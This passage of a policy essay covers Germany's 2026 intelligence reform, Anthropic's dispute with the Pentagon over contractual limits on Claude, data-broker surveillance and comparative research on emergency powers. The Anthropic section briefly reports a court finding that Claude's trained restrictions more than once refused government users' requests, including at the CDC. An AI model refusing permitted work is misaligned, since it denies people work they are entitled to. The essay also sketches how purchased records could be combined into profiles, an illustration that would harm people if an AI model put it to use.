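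The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, could therefore run a search that the Act would forbid the police to run. If the police used the same system in a criminal case, the Act would cover that use. It is less clear whether the Act applies when the BfV runs the search and gives the police only a name. If it does not, German constitutional law would be the main limit, as with the similar exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention.

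### The intelligence reform of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag voted 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions, to reform the law governing both the BfV and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats supported the reform, the AfD and the Left opposed it, and nearly all the Greens who took part abstained.

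Ministers defended the reform in the language of militant democracy. At the first reading in September, Nina Warken, the chancellery minister responsible for the BND, said the aim was to strengthen it against hybrid attacks, which combine sabotage, cyberattacks, espionage and propaganda. Hausding (2026), in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, also quotes the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, as saying that protecting the constitution means protecting democracy. Like Amodei's argument, the government's was an altered form of Loewenstein's doctrine, in which the enemy is a foreign state and many of the powers apply at home.

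#### What the services may do

The law gives the BfV several new ways of collecting and analysing data, which beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) sets out:

- It may use AI to analyse data and may compare pictures of people with images on the internet.
- It may read data from devices, monitor encrypted communications and secretly search computers remotely.
- It may demand information from payment services, online platforms and carmakers.
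- Its officers may secretly enter homes under strict conditions, for example to copy data from a device or disable a weapon. They need approval beforehand.

The biggest change is that the BfV may also act on what it learns, by taking "protective measures" against objects and computer systems in cases of particular danger. Its officers could make explosives harmless, block or redirect the data in a cyberattack, delete or falsify data stored for use in an attack, and feed false information to the people involved. The BND may take active measures too, such as shutting down the server of a state hacking group stealing data from German companies.

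Both services also gain access to cameras run by companies and other authorities. An amendment limited this access to particular cameras and barred the BfV from using the Federal Police's own biometric recognition, according to Leisegang and Biselli. The same amendment, which the coalition added three days before the vote, let the BfV investigate organised crime that supports anti-constitutional activity. The official explanation sets a low bar, since it can be enough that a criminal network is of a type that, in the authorities' experience, anti-constitutional groups use for support. The likely target is an organisation such as Hezbollah, which has used drug trafficking to raise money, but the wording would cover much more.

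Online face matching will produce false matches whatever the law requires. Suppose the BfV compares one photograph with a billion faces, and the software wrongly matches one face in 10 million. The search would return about 100 strangers, along with the right person if that person is online. An analyst would have to rule out each stranger, probably by looking further into their lives.

#### The evidence of a threat

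The government pointed to plots to kill German arms executives and to a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport. Martin Jäger, the president of the BND, said in October that Russia was waging a "shadow war" against Germany. He saw no sign of a large Russian attack on NATO but said smaller military actions were possible, especially in the Baltic region. His account is more credible because it distinguishes between more and less likely dangers.

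Ministers also say that Germany stopped several terrorist attacks only because foreign services, including American ones, supplied the decisive tip. That dependence looks riskier since Section 702 lapsed. Some reform was unavoidable anyway, because the Constitutional Court had told parliament to correct the BND's rules on communications between Germany and other countries by the end of 2026.

This evidence supports some of the new powers much better than others. A service that finds a hostile server has good reason to want to switch it off. Benamor (2026), in *Verfassungsrechtliches Ballett*, argues that the BND's foreign work has a different kind of justification, because Germany needs it to act abroad and in security policy. But neither the drone nor the plots show that the BfV needs the power to search the internet for anyone's face. The Greens drew a similar distinction. Their security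 spokesman, Konstantin von Notz, welcomed the rules for the BND and called the vote good for the country's security. But he rejected the BfV's part because it allowed biometric searches without meaningful thresholds and let the service recruit informants as young as 16.

#### What the experts objected to

At a Bundestag hearing in October, experts said that the bill promoted mass surveillance, ended the separation of police and intelligence services and provided too little oversight. One said they had never seen a provision as obviously unconstitutional as one in the bill (Leisegang, 2026, *„Ich habe noch nie eine Vorschrift gesehen, die so offensichtlich verfassungswidrig ist“*).

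The separation goes back to the Allied occupation. Rösch (2025) explains in *Die „Verpolizeilichung“ der Nachrichtendienste* that the victorious powers wanted to prevent another Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, so they insisted on intelligence services that could not use force. In a 2022 case about Bavaria, the Constitutional Court let domestic intelligence services watch people earlier than the police may, largely because the services cannot arrest or search anyone themselves. Those lower thresholds become much harder to justify if the BfV can break into a flat and tamper with what it finds there. This is probably the reform's greatest legal weakness, and it affects the AI powers too, because the service that holds them can start surveillance before there is an identifiable danger.

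Sonja Eichwede, a Social Democrat, replied that the separation remains, because the BfV may step in only when the police cannot. Timu (2026), in *Vom Aufklären zum Abwehren*, accepts that the BfV and the police stay formally separate but argues that the draft mixed their roles. He adds that the constitution gives only the Federal Criminal Police Office the task of averting international terrorism. Bäcker (2026), in *So etwas tut ein Rechtsstaat nicht*, says the protective measures undercut basic standards of the rule of law to an unprecedented extent.

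Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, complain that the bill's AI provisions disregard established legal requirements on the grounds of urgency. They also find it hard to understand why the BND and the BfV face different limits, when the BfV deserves the stricter control. They are right that it does, because the BfV works mainly inside Germany and watches political groups as well as spies.

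Some of the fears went too far. Meiertöns (2026), in *Keine „Lizenz zum Töten“*, argues that the constitution, which forbids acts that disturb peace between nations, already rules out many of the feared operations, including killings. In *Das Trennungsgebot zwischen Misstrauensspiralen und kämpferischer Demokratie* (2026), the historian Constantin Goschler argues that the old separation encouraged the BfV to watch more and more people, because watching was all it could do. He would therefore accept a "real secret service", provided it watched only concrete threats. That is a sensible trade, but the amendment on organised crime took the BfV in the opposite direction.

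#### Who checks the services

The reform transfers oversight to the Independent Control Council, which parliament created in 2021 to supervise the BND's surveillance abroad. Former federal judges make up its court-like body. Under the 2021 law they serve for twelve years, which gives them more independence than members of the G10 Commission, who serve for one parliamentary term. Eichwede said somebody would check every active measure and every intrusion into a computer system beforehand.

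Former judges will do at least part of the checking on the BfV, so Clara Bünger of the Left overstated the problem when she told the Bundestag that the service would act without any judicial control. But the judges will meet in secret, and the person affected will have no lawyer there. The council will protect people only if it can look at the service's own files and has enough staff to do so. In Poland, judges approved the use of Pegasus without seeing the full files. Leisegang and Biselli expect one of the late additions, a check before the BND enters a home in Germany, to have little effect.

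Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, accepts that the threat has grown but thinks oversight as a whole has become worse. His *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026) argues that the government's draft combined unprecedented powers with weaker rights for the people affected, weaker independent supervision and less transparency. Warken says the reform strengthens both the council and parliament's control. Both can be partly right, because a single strong council may check individual operations better than several weaker bodies but leave the public knowing less.

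#### Taking the law to court

After the Bundestag's vote, the reform bill still had to go through the Bundesrat, and the president then had to sign it before it could be published and take effect. Once it takes effect, people who can show that it directly affects their rights have a year to file a constitutional complaint.

A quarter of the Bundestag's members, or 158 of 630, can also ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. The Greens and the Left together have 149 members and the AfD has 150, so neither side can reach 158 without help from the other or from the governing parties. A state government can make the same request on its own, and the AfD has led one of the sixteen since 8 December 2026.

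### The AfD government in Saxony-Anhalt

AfD politician Ulrich Siegmund became premier of Saxony-Anhalt in the second round of voting with 44 votes, two more than he needed, according to ZDFheute's *AfD-Politiker Siegmund im zweiten Wahlgang zum Ministerpräsidenten von Sachsen-Anhalt gewählt* (2026). Five of those votes came from another party, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left left the chamber before he took the oath, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Newsblog zur Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026). His cabinet was already complete, according to Lausitzer Rundschau's *Liveticker Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026).

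The AfD has no majority of its own in the state parliament, so it will need other votes to change the law, but it can give orders without them. *„Eine bundesweite Gefahr“* (Thiel and Trapp, 2026) discusses what a state government can do in that position. The interior minister runs the police and the state's domestic intelligence service, sets their priorities and can replace some of their leaders. The intelligence service had been watching the AfD's state branch, which it classified as extremist.

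Security officials worried about this well before the vote in parliament. Days after September's election, n-tv's *Verfassungsschützer wollen sich vor AfD-Regierung schützen* (2026) reported fears that an AfD government would change the service's staff and that sensitive information could reach Russia. The federal and state services share a database called NADIS, which holds records on people they have watched or vetted. An AfD minister in Magdeburg, the state capital, could therefore gain access to information gathered in other states.

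#### Restricting cooperation with a state

In September, n-tv's *Innenminister wollen Geheimdaten-Schutz vor AfD prüfen* (2026) reported that interior ministers might keep some information about Russia from an AfD-run ministry. The November reform went further, allowing restrictions on cooperation with individual states if there are factual indications that such cooperation would considerably harm "overwhelmingly important security interests" of the federation or a state. Pforzheimer Zeitung describes this as a precaution in case the AfD takes over a state's interior ministry.

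The AfD's Christian Wirth called the clause a "Lex AfD", a law made for one party. He told the Bundestag that it could cut a state office off from shared information, and that the BfV could decide this alone in urgent cases. His complaint has some merit, because a federal agency could treat an AfD-led government as a security risk even though no court has ruled the party unconstitutional. West Germany's vetting weakened the party privilege in a similar way.

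The clause is still much easier to defend than the vetting was. It leaves the elected government in office and in charge of its own police and intelligence service. It also requires facts about a risk to security, so a party's name alone should not be enough. A leaked list of informants could get people killed, and no later court ruling could undo that. The clause's weak point is the BfV's power to act alone in an emergency. A short deadline for a court to confirm the BfV's decision would protect the state without exposing the informants.

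The restriction also has practical limits. Saxony-Anhalt's service keeps the files it already holds and the names of informants it runs itself. If the BfV withholds too much, the state's police may miss an attack, and the AfD could blame the federal government for it.

#### From unanimity to thirteen votes

The interior ministers also changed the voting rule at their regular conference. Resolutions now need the support of 13 of the 16 state ministers instead of all 16, so a single AfD minister could not block them.

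Dobrindt supported the change and said he was not thinking only of the AfD. The Left was negotiating to join Berlin's next government, and he thought an interior minister there might also refuse to agree with the others. The new rule is fairly harmless because the conference mostly coordinates policy and states still decide for themselves. But his remark shows how quickly a precaution against one party can extend to another that nobody is proposing to ban. The rule also protects the conference only while the AfD runs fewer than four interior ministries, since four could block decisions together.

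#### If the federal government were hostile

Both precautions assume that the danger comes from a state and that the federal government is loyal to the constitution. If the federal government were hostile instead, the clause would do little for a state that wanted to keep its files from the BfV, because the clause restricts cooperation with states and the federal interior minister supervises the BfV. A hostile minister could even have the BfV declare an emergency and stop sharing intelligence with states run by the opposition. Those states could sue, but they would have to protect their citizens without federal intelligence until a court ruled.

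The thirteen-vote rule would not help much either, because the federal interior minister is not one of the sixteen voters and can direct the BfV without their permission. Having sixteen separate police forces would still make it harder to control the country from one ministry, but this advantage shrinks as federal agencies gain access to more of the states' data.

The Independent Control Council would be a better obstacle, because its judges serve long terms and would remain in office after an election brought a hostile government to power. But ordinary law establishes the council and sets the conditions for using AI or entering a home. Such a government could try to weaken these protections with a simple majority in the Bundestag, though the Constitutional Court might object. The AfD's conduct so far gives little reason to expect that it would preserve them. One of its speakers called the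 reform a step towards a new Stasi, East Germany's secret police, but the party also put forward its own motion to strengthen the BND's operational powers.

Limits on what the services collect would last longer than limits on who may see it. A future minister can rewrite access rules in weeks, but would need much longer to rebuild records that earlier governments never gathered or had already deleted. Collection limits would also help the AfD's opponents in Saxony-Anhalt now, because a new minister could not get files on them that the state's service does not have.

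## Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits set by contract

In Germany, parliament and the Constitutional Court decide what the security services may do with AI, but in the United States a supplier tried to set some of the limits itself. Anthropic's chief executive had argued that democracies should arm themselves with AI but never use it for mass surveillance at home. The company sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out two uses. In 2026 the Trump administration demanded that Anthropic drop those terms and punished it when it refused.

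### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms. The Pentagon could use Claude for some things that ordinary customers could not, such as offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat these limits as a security problem, and while the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

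In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, traded drafts for three months.

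On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second that its product was essential. He refused the demand and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

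On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies with no military role, including the housing finance regulator, dropped Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

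### Two courts, two answers

In 2010, Congress created the first of the two powers that Hegseth used, because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Amodei says the government had never before applied the label to an American company. As in COINTELPRO, officials used a power meant for foreign enemies against a domestic critic.

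Hegseth also relied on a 2018 law, which Anthropic had to challenge in a different court, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider bans, but the Pentagon's technology chief insisted that the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). Lin's case did not cover the second designation, made under the 2018 law, and in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to MeriTalk.

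The two courts then reached opposite conclusions:

| Question | Judge Lin, California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law cover Anthropic's conduct? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon punish the company for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term it considered essential |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
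| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three measures had been taken. In it, he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later backed away from that claim. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the department tests each new version itself. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The government's file did not show which milder measures officials had considered, although the law requires them to find that no milder measure would be enough.

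Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two of the reasons: restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a company's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

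The majority's worry about refusals is reasonable, because behavior that a company trains into a model remains wherever the model is used, and no test will find all of it. But the evidence in California made refusals look like a smaller problem. The best-documented case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the overseas operation.

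Lin had the better argument about the label itself. Officials who feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to force the company to keep supplying them, or sent it a new draft contract the day after calling it a threat. The question of retaliation is closer, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and criticised them in public during the same weeks. That makes it hard to tell whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the punishment. The breadth of the bans suggests that the criticism mattered a good deal, since ending the contract would have dealt with the refusal.

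On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Unless the full court intervenes, the label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them.

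Neither court ruled on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. Everyone involved, including Anthropic, accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). The parts of the contract that it published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The company said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the first version based these limits largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism from its users and others, OpenAI added a term barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with personal data bought from companies.

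That added term addresses bought data more directly than a general ban on "mass surveillance" does, but the word "intentionally" weakens it. Under Section 702, the intelligence agencies collect many Americans' messages without targeting any of them, and they could describe the results of a broad AI search the same way. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

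Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the ban. Google reportedly followed in April with a contract that describes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight as unintended uses, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Several companies therefore accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, sometimes with promises that sounded like the limits Anthropic had wanted.

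### What agencies can buy without a warrant

The dispute would have mattered less if "lawful" had already excluded mass surveillance. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But that ruling concerned records the government had compelled a company to hand over, and federal agencies have taken the position that they can buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant, as any other customer can.

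Brokers gather much of this data from phone apps and online advertising. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it had searched purchased location data from phones in the United States without warrants. The National Security Agency later confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' internet connections. In his statement, Amodei says the government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, and argues that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

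An invented example shows how that could work:

1. An agency buys phone locations that carry advertising identifiers instead of names. One phone spends its nights at a particular house and its weekdays at a school. Public property records name the owner of the house, and the school's website lists her as a teacher.
2. The agency buys browsing records that carry the same identifier. Someone using the phone has read about a teachers' strike and about treatment for depression.
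3. It buys sightings of number plates from a company that runs roadside cameras. The teacher's car is near a mosque on most Fridays and outside a party's campaign office on Tuesday evenings.
4. Software looks for phones that are often close to hers. One belongs to a local journalist, and the two phones were in the same café three times in the fortnight before the journalist published leaked school documents.

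None of the sellers knew all of this, and each purchase may have been lawful. Together, the purchases give the agency the teacher's name, job, probable religion, health, politics and contact with the press. Some of this may be wrong, since she may just be driving her mother to the mosque, or her son may have borrowed the phone. But an official looking for the source of the leak would have a suspect without having gone to a judge.

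Until recently, labour costs protected most people from this. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to build such a profile. At 2,000 working hours a year, profiling 260 million American adults would take 260,000 analysts a year. If a language model instead reads 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) about each person, at one dollar per million tokens, the cost is ten cents a person, or $26 million in total, plus the price of the data. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, a large agency could afford it.

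Germany's Constitutional Court would treat combining the records as a new intrusion that needs its own justification. Under American law, legality depends mostly on how the government obtained each record. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court recognised that many location points together reveal far more than one does, but it has not applied that reasoning to records the government buys.

#### Attempts to close the gap

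The House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never passed the bill. In March 2026, as part of the fight over Section 702, members of both parties reintroduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which includes a similar restriction. Congress had not passed it when Section 702 lapsed in June. Also in March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill that would write a version of Anthropic's two limits into law by restricting the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

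In 2025, Montana went further than Congress by becoming the first state to bar its own authorities from buying several kinds of sensitive data without court approval. That May, however, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a proposed rule that would have restricted what data brokers could sell.

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts some sales, but only to foreigners. It limits deals that would give China, Russia and a few other countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk, including the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices. The US government therefore treats this data as dangerous for an authoritarian rival to have, but its own agencies can still buy it.

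### The government's case and the company's

The Pentagon's argument is essentially democratic. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress makes the law, and officials who misuse AI can lose their jobs or go to prison, but voters cannot remove Amodei. On this view, a company that may forbid a lawful use of its product is making policy for the whole country, and the next company might object to defending Taiwan rather than to watching Americans. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the only outside group to file a brief for the government in Washington, adds that a supplier can endanger an operation by attaching conditions to its technology, even if it does not intend sabotage.

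"Mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition, so someone has to decide whether a particular search counts, perhaps during an emergency. Michael said that Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If that account is right, commanders had good reason to object, because soldiers cannot wait for a company's lawyers.

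The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two restrictions therefore constrain the military less than the dispute implied. But these are the intentions of current officials, and a later secretary could change them without telling anyone.

Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is a poor guide when Congress wrote the law before the technology existed. Deferring to elected officials doesn't settle the question if they have never debated it. Amodei said that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and that his company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks wrong or unsafe. Companies refuse business all the time, and a right to refuse means little if the government can respond by trying to cut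 off the company's other customers.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would hold however good the software became. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because present models are not reliable enough, and he offered to help improve them. He also said such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The restriction on weapons could therefore disappear as the models improve. His ban on surveillance would not protect foreigners, because he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

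The Pentagon is right that a company should not have the final say over how a democracy defends itself. But that doesn't mean the company must sell, or that officials may punish it for publicly explaining why it won't.

### Whether a supplier's refusal can protect citizens

A constitutional limit binds the government whether or not the government agrees to it, and a court can enforce it. Anthropic's limits, which Lin described as "purely contractual", had neither quality. The company could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each prompt. If an agency had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak. The judges who approved Pegasus in Poland saw too little of each case, but they at least received an application. The people under surveillance would have been even worse off than Anthropic, because someone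 who is not a party to a contract generally cannot sue over it, even if they learn that it was broken.

The terms were also negotiable. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions within a few months and kept the last two at great expense. It told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A company with less money or less committed shareholders might well have given in, and Anthropic's directors could change their minds at the next renewal. The public would have no vote and might not hear of the change.

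The Pentagon then found other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that about 90 per cent of classified AI work had already been transferred. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that governments buy AI from several developers, but this competition also makes any single company's refusal easy to get round. In Seoul, a colonel's forty-minute delay mattered because Yoon had no time to replace him, whereas the Pentagon had six months to replace Anthropic.

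The government can also override a supplier. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act allows this. Constantin also reports that a presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without the government's approval if the armed forces depend on it. Commanders have good reason to want software that does not change during a battle. But the rule may also stop a company from tightening its safeguards after it discovers abuse, when tighter safeguards would be most useful.

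A European developer that refused a military use would have even less to rely on. Constantin notes that the AI Act exempts defence and national security, which would leave the developer with only its contract.

Anthropic's refusal did bring publicity. Before February 2026, few people outside the field knew that the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept every lawful use, or how much surveillance that phrase might permit. The dispute pushed OpenAI to publish and then tighten its terms, and it gave Slotkin's bill a concrete subject. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges filed briefs on Anthropic's side. In this respect, the company acted more like a whistleblower than a court, and it drew attention to the risk before any known abuse, which leakers rarely do.

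The punishment makes another such warning less likely. Most suppliers depend on government work or on customers who do, and they have now seen that a company can be punished for refusing publicly. If the September ruling stands, a future defence secretary could use the same label against the next company that objects, including one that has found evidence of illegal surveillance. A law like Slotkin's would spare companies the choice between objecting and staying silent, because it would bind the Pentagon regardless of supplier.

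## Cross-country evidence on emergency powers, party bans and AI surveillance

Poland's government spied on its opponents and the United States ended its bulk collection of call records, but neither case shows what usually happens when a democracy takes defensive powers. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing many countries. They know most about states of emergency, much less about party bans, and least about AI surveillance.

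### How governments use emergencies

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have produced much of the evidence on emergencies. They score constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and classified 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments violated the constitution more often than democratic ones. Surprisingly, declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Perhaps governments that expected to lose the vote declared an emergency without holding it.

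The pandemic reversed the finding about autocracies. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) report that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely among democracies, and that better rule of law raised the risk. This may partly reflect what the study measures, since a democracy with detailed rules can act unlawfully by skipping one required vote, while an autocrat can do far more harm without breaking any rule. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because unlawful behaviour was also more common under constitutions that gave governments more emergency power.

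Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends a good deal on how researchers calculate it. Both figures are relative increases. If 4 per cent of democracies eroded in an ordinary year, for example, a 75 per cent increase would make it 7 per cent, and most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

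The main weakness of this evidence is that governments do not declare emergencies at random. A country in crisis may be losing its democracy anyway, and a leader who wants more power may declare an emergency to get it. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse.

Terrorism is closer to the foreign threats that governments cite to justify AI surveillance. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that more attacks made an emergency more likely, and that an emergency generally led to substantially more repression. Governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike them. Countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks.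 This is a reason to doubt that emergencies prevent terrorism, though governments may declare them where terrorists are most active.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* finds a clear link between emergencies and democratic decline in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Its cases can show how leaders misuse emergencies, but not how often an emergency does no lasting harm, because democracy came under attack in every case.

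### The dispute over the ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the best-known statement of the ratchet effect, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew in each crisis and never fully shrank back. After the September 11 attacks, civil libertarians used the same idea to argue that judges should not defer to the president in an emergency.

Two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule (2003), rejected the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies*. They argued that nobody had explained why powers could rise in a crisis but not fall afterwards. They also thought it implausible that people would keep agreeing to emergency measures if they knew the measures would become permanent. They attributed the long-run growth of executive power to technology and population change, and added that individual rights had expanded too, which a ratchet would not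 predict.

Critics have proposed several mechanisms. Higgs argued that living through a crisis changes people's ideology, so they come to accept a larger government. The legal scholar Oren Gross argued that each emergency becomes the baseline for judging the next, so measures that once looked extreme start to seem moderate. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* points to constitutional design, because constitutions cover how an emergency begins in far more detail than how it must end. Mark Tushnet, another law professor, stressed that emergencies make new and possibly bad policies politically feasible. Posner and Vermeule agreed in their reply, *Emergencies and Political Change*, but said that good can also come from such upheaval.

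*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), the best test of the dispute, measures how quickly countries regained their earlier institutional quality and protection of civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very rapidly, which contradicts the idea that every emergency has lasting effects. But countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power took longer, and some may never have recovered in practice. These findings support Posner and Vermeule's rejection of a general law, but also their critics' claim that some emergencies do lasting damage.

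This evidence is less reassuring about surveillance, because a country's civil liberties score can recover after a curfew ends even if the police keep a database they built during it. Surveillance can also outlast an emergency because agencies come to rely on it and work in secret. This is the kind of mechanism Posner and Vermeule found missing from the argument that emergency powers persist.

### What happened to pandemic powers

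The pandemic was an unusually good test of emergency powers because so many governments took similar ones within weeks. In the first wave, 99 governments declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) point out in *This time is different?* that more governments did so at once than ever before, and that many used the emergency to restrict the media.

Several democracies gave up their tracking systems. Britain closed its contact-tracing app in April 2023, and Germany's app stopped issuing warnings at about the same time. Both apps stored contact records on users' phones, so the state never had a central list of who had met whom. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022 under a two-year sunset clause.

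Israel's experience was more mixed. In March 2020 the government let the domestic security service use its counterterrorism phone tracking to find people who had been near a coronavirus carrier. The Supreme Court first required legislation and then, in March 2021, restricted the tracking to people who would not cooperate with contact tracers. The government brought the tracking back that November for the Omicron variant but dropped it within days. Courts and politicians limited the tracking, but the security service had the capability before the pandemic and kept it afterwards.

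Singapore shows how data stored centrally for one purpose can end up being used for another. Ministers promised that its TraceTogether system would be used only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 the government admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime. The government shut the system down in 2023 and said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for records connected with the murder.

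In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, officials turned the health codes of more than 1,300 people red in June 2022, mostly customers of failed banks who wanted to protest. People with a red code could not use public transport or enter most buildings. The authorities later punished five officials, but the episode showed how easily officials could use a health system to stop a demonstration.

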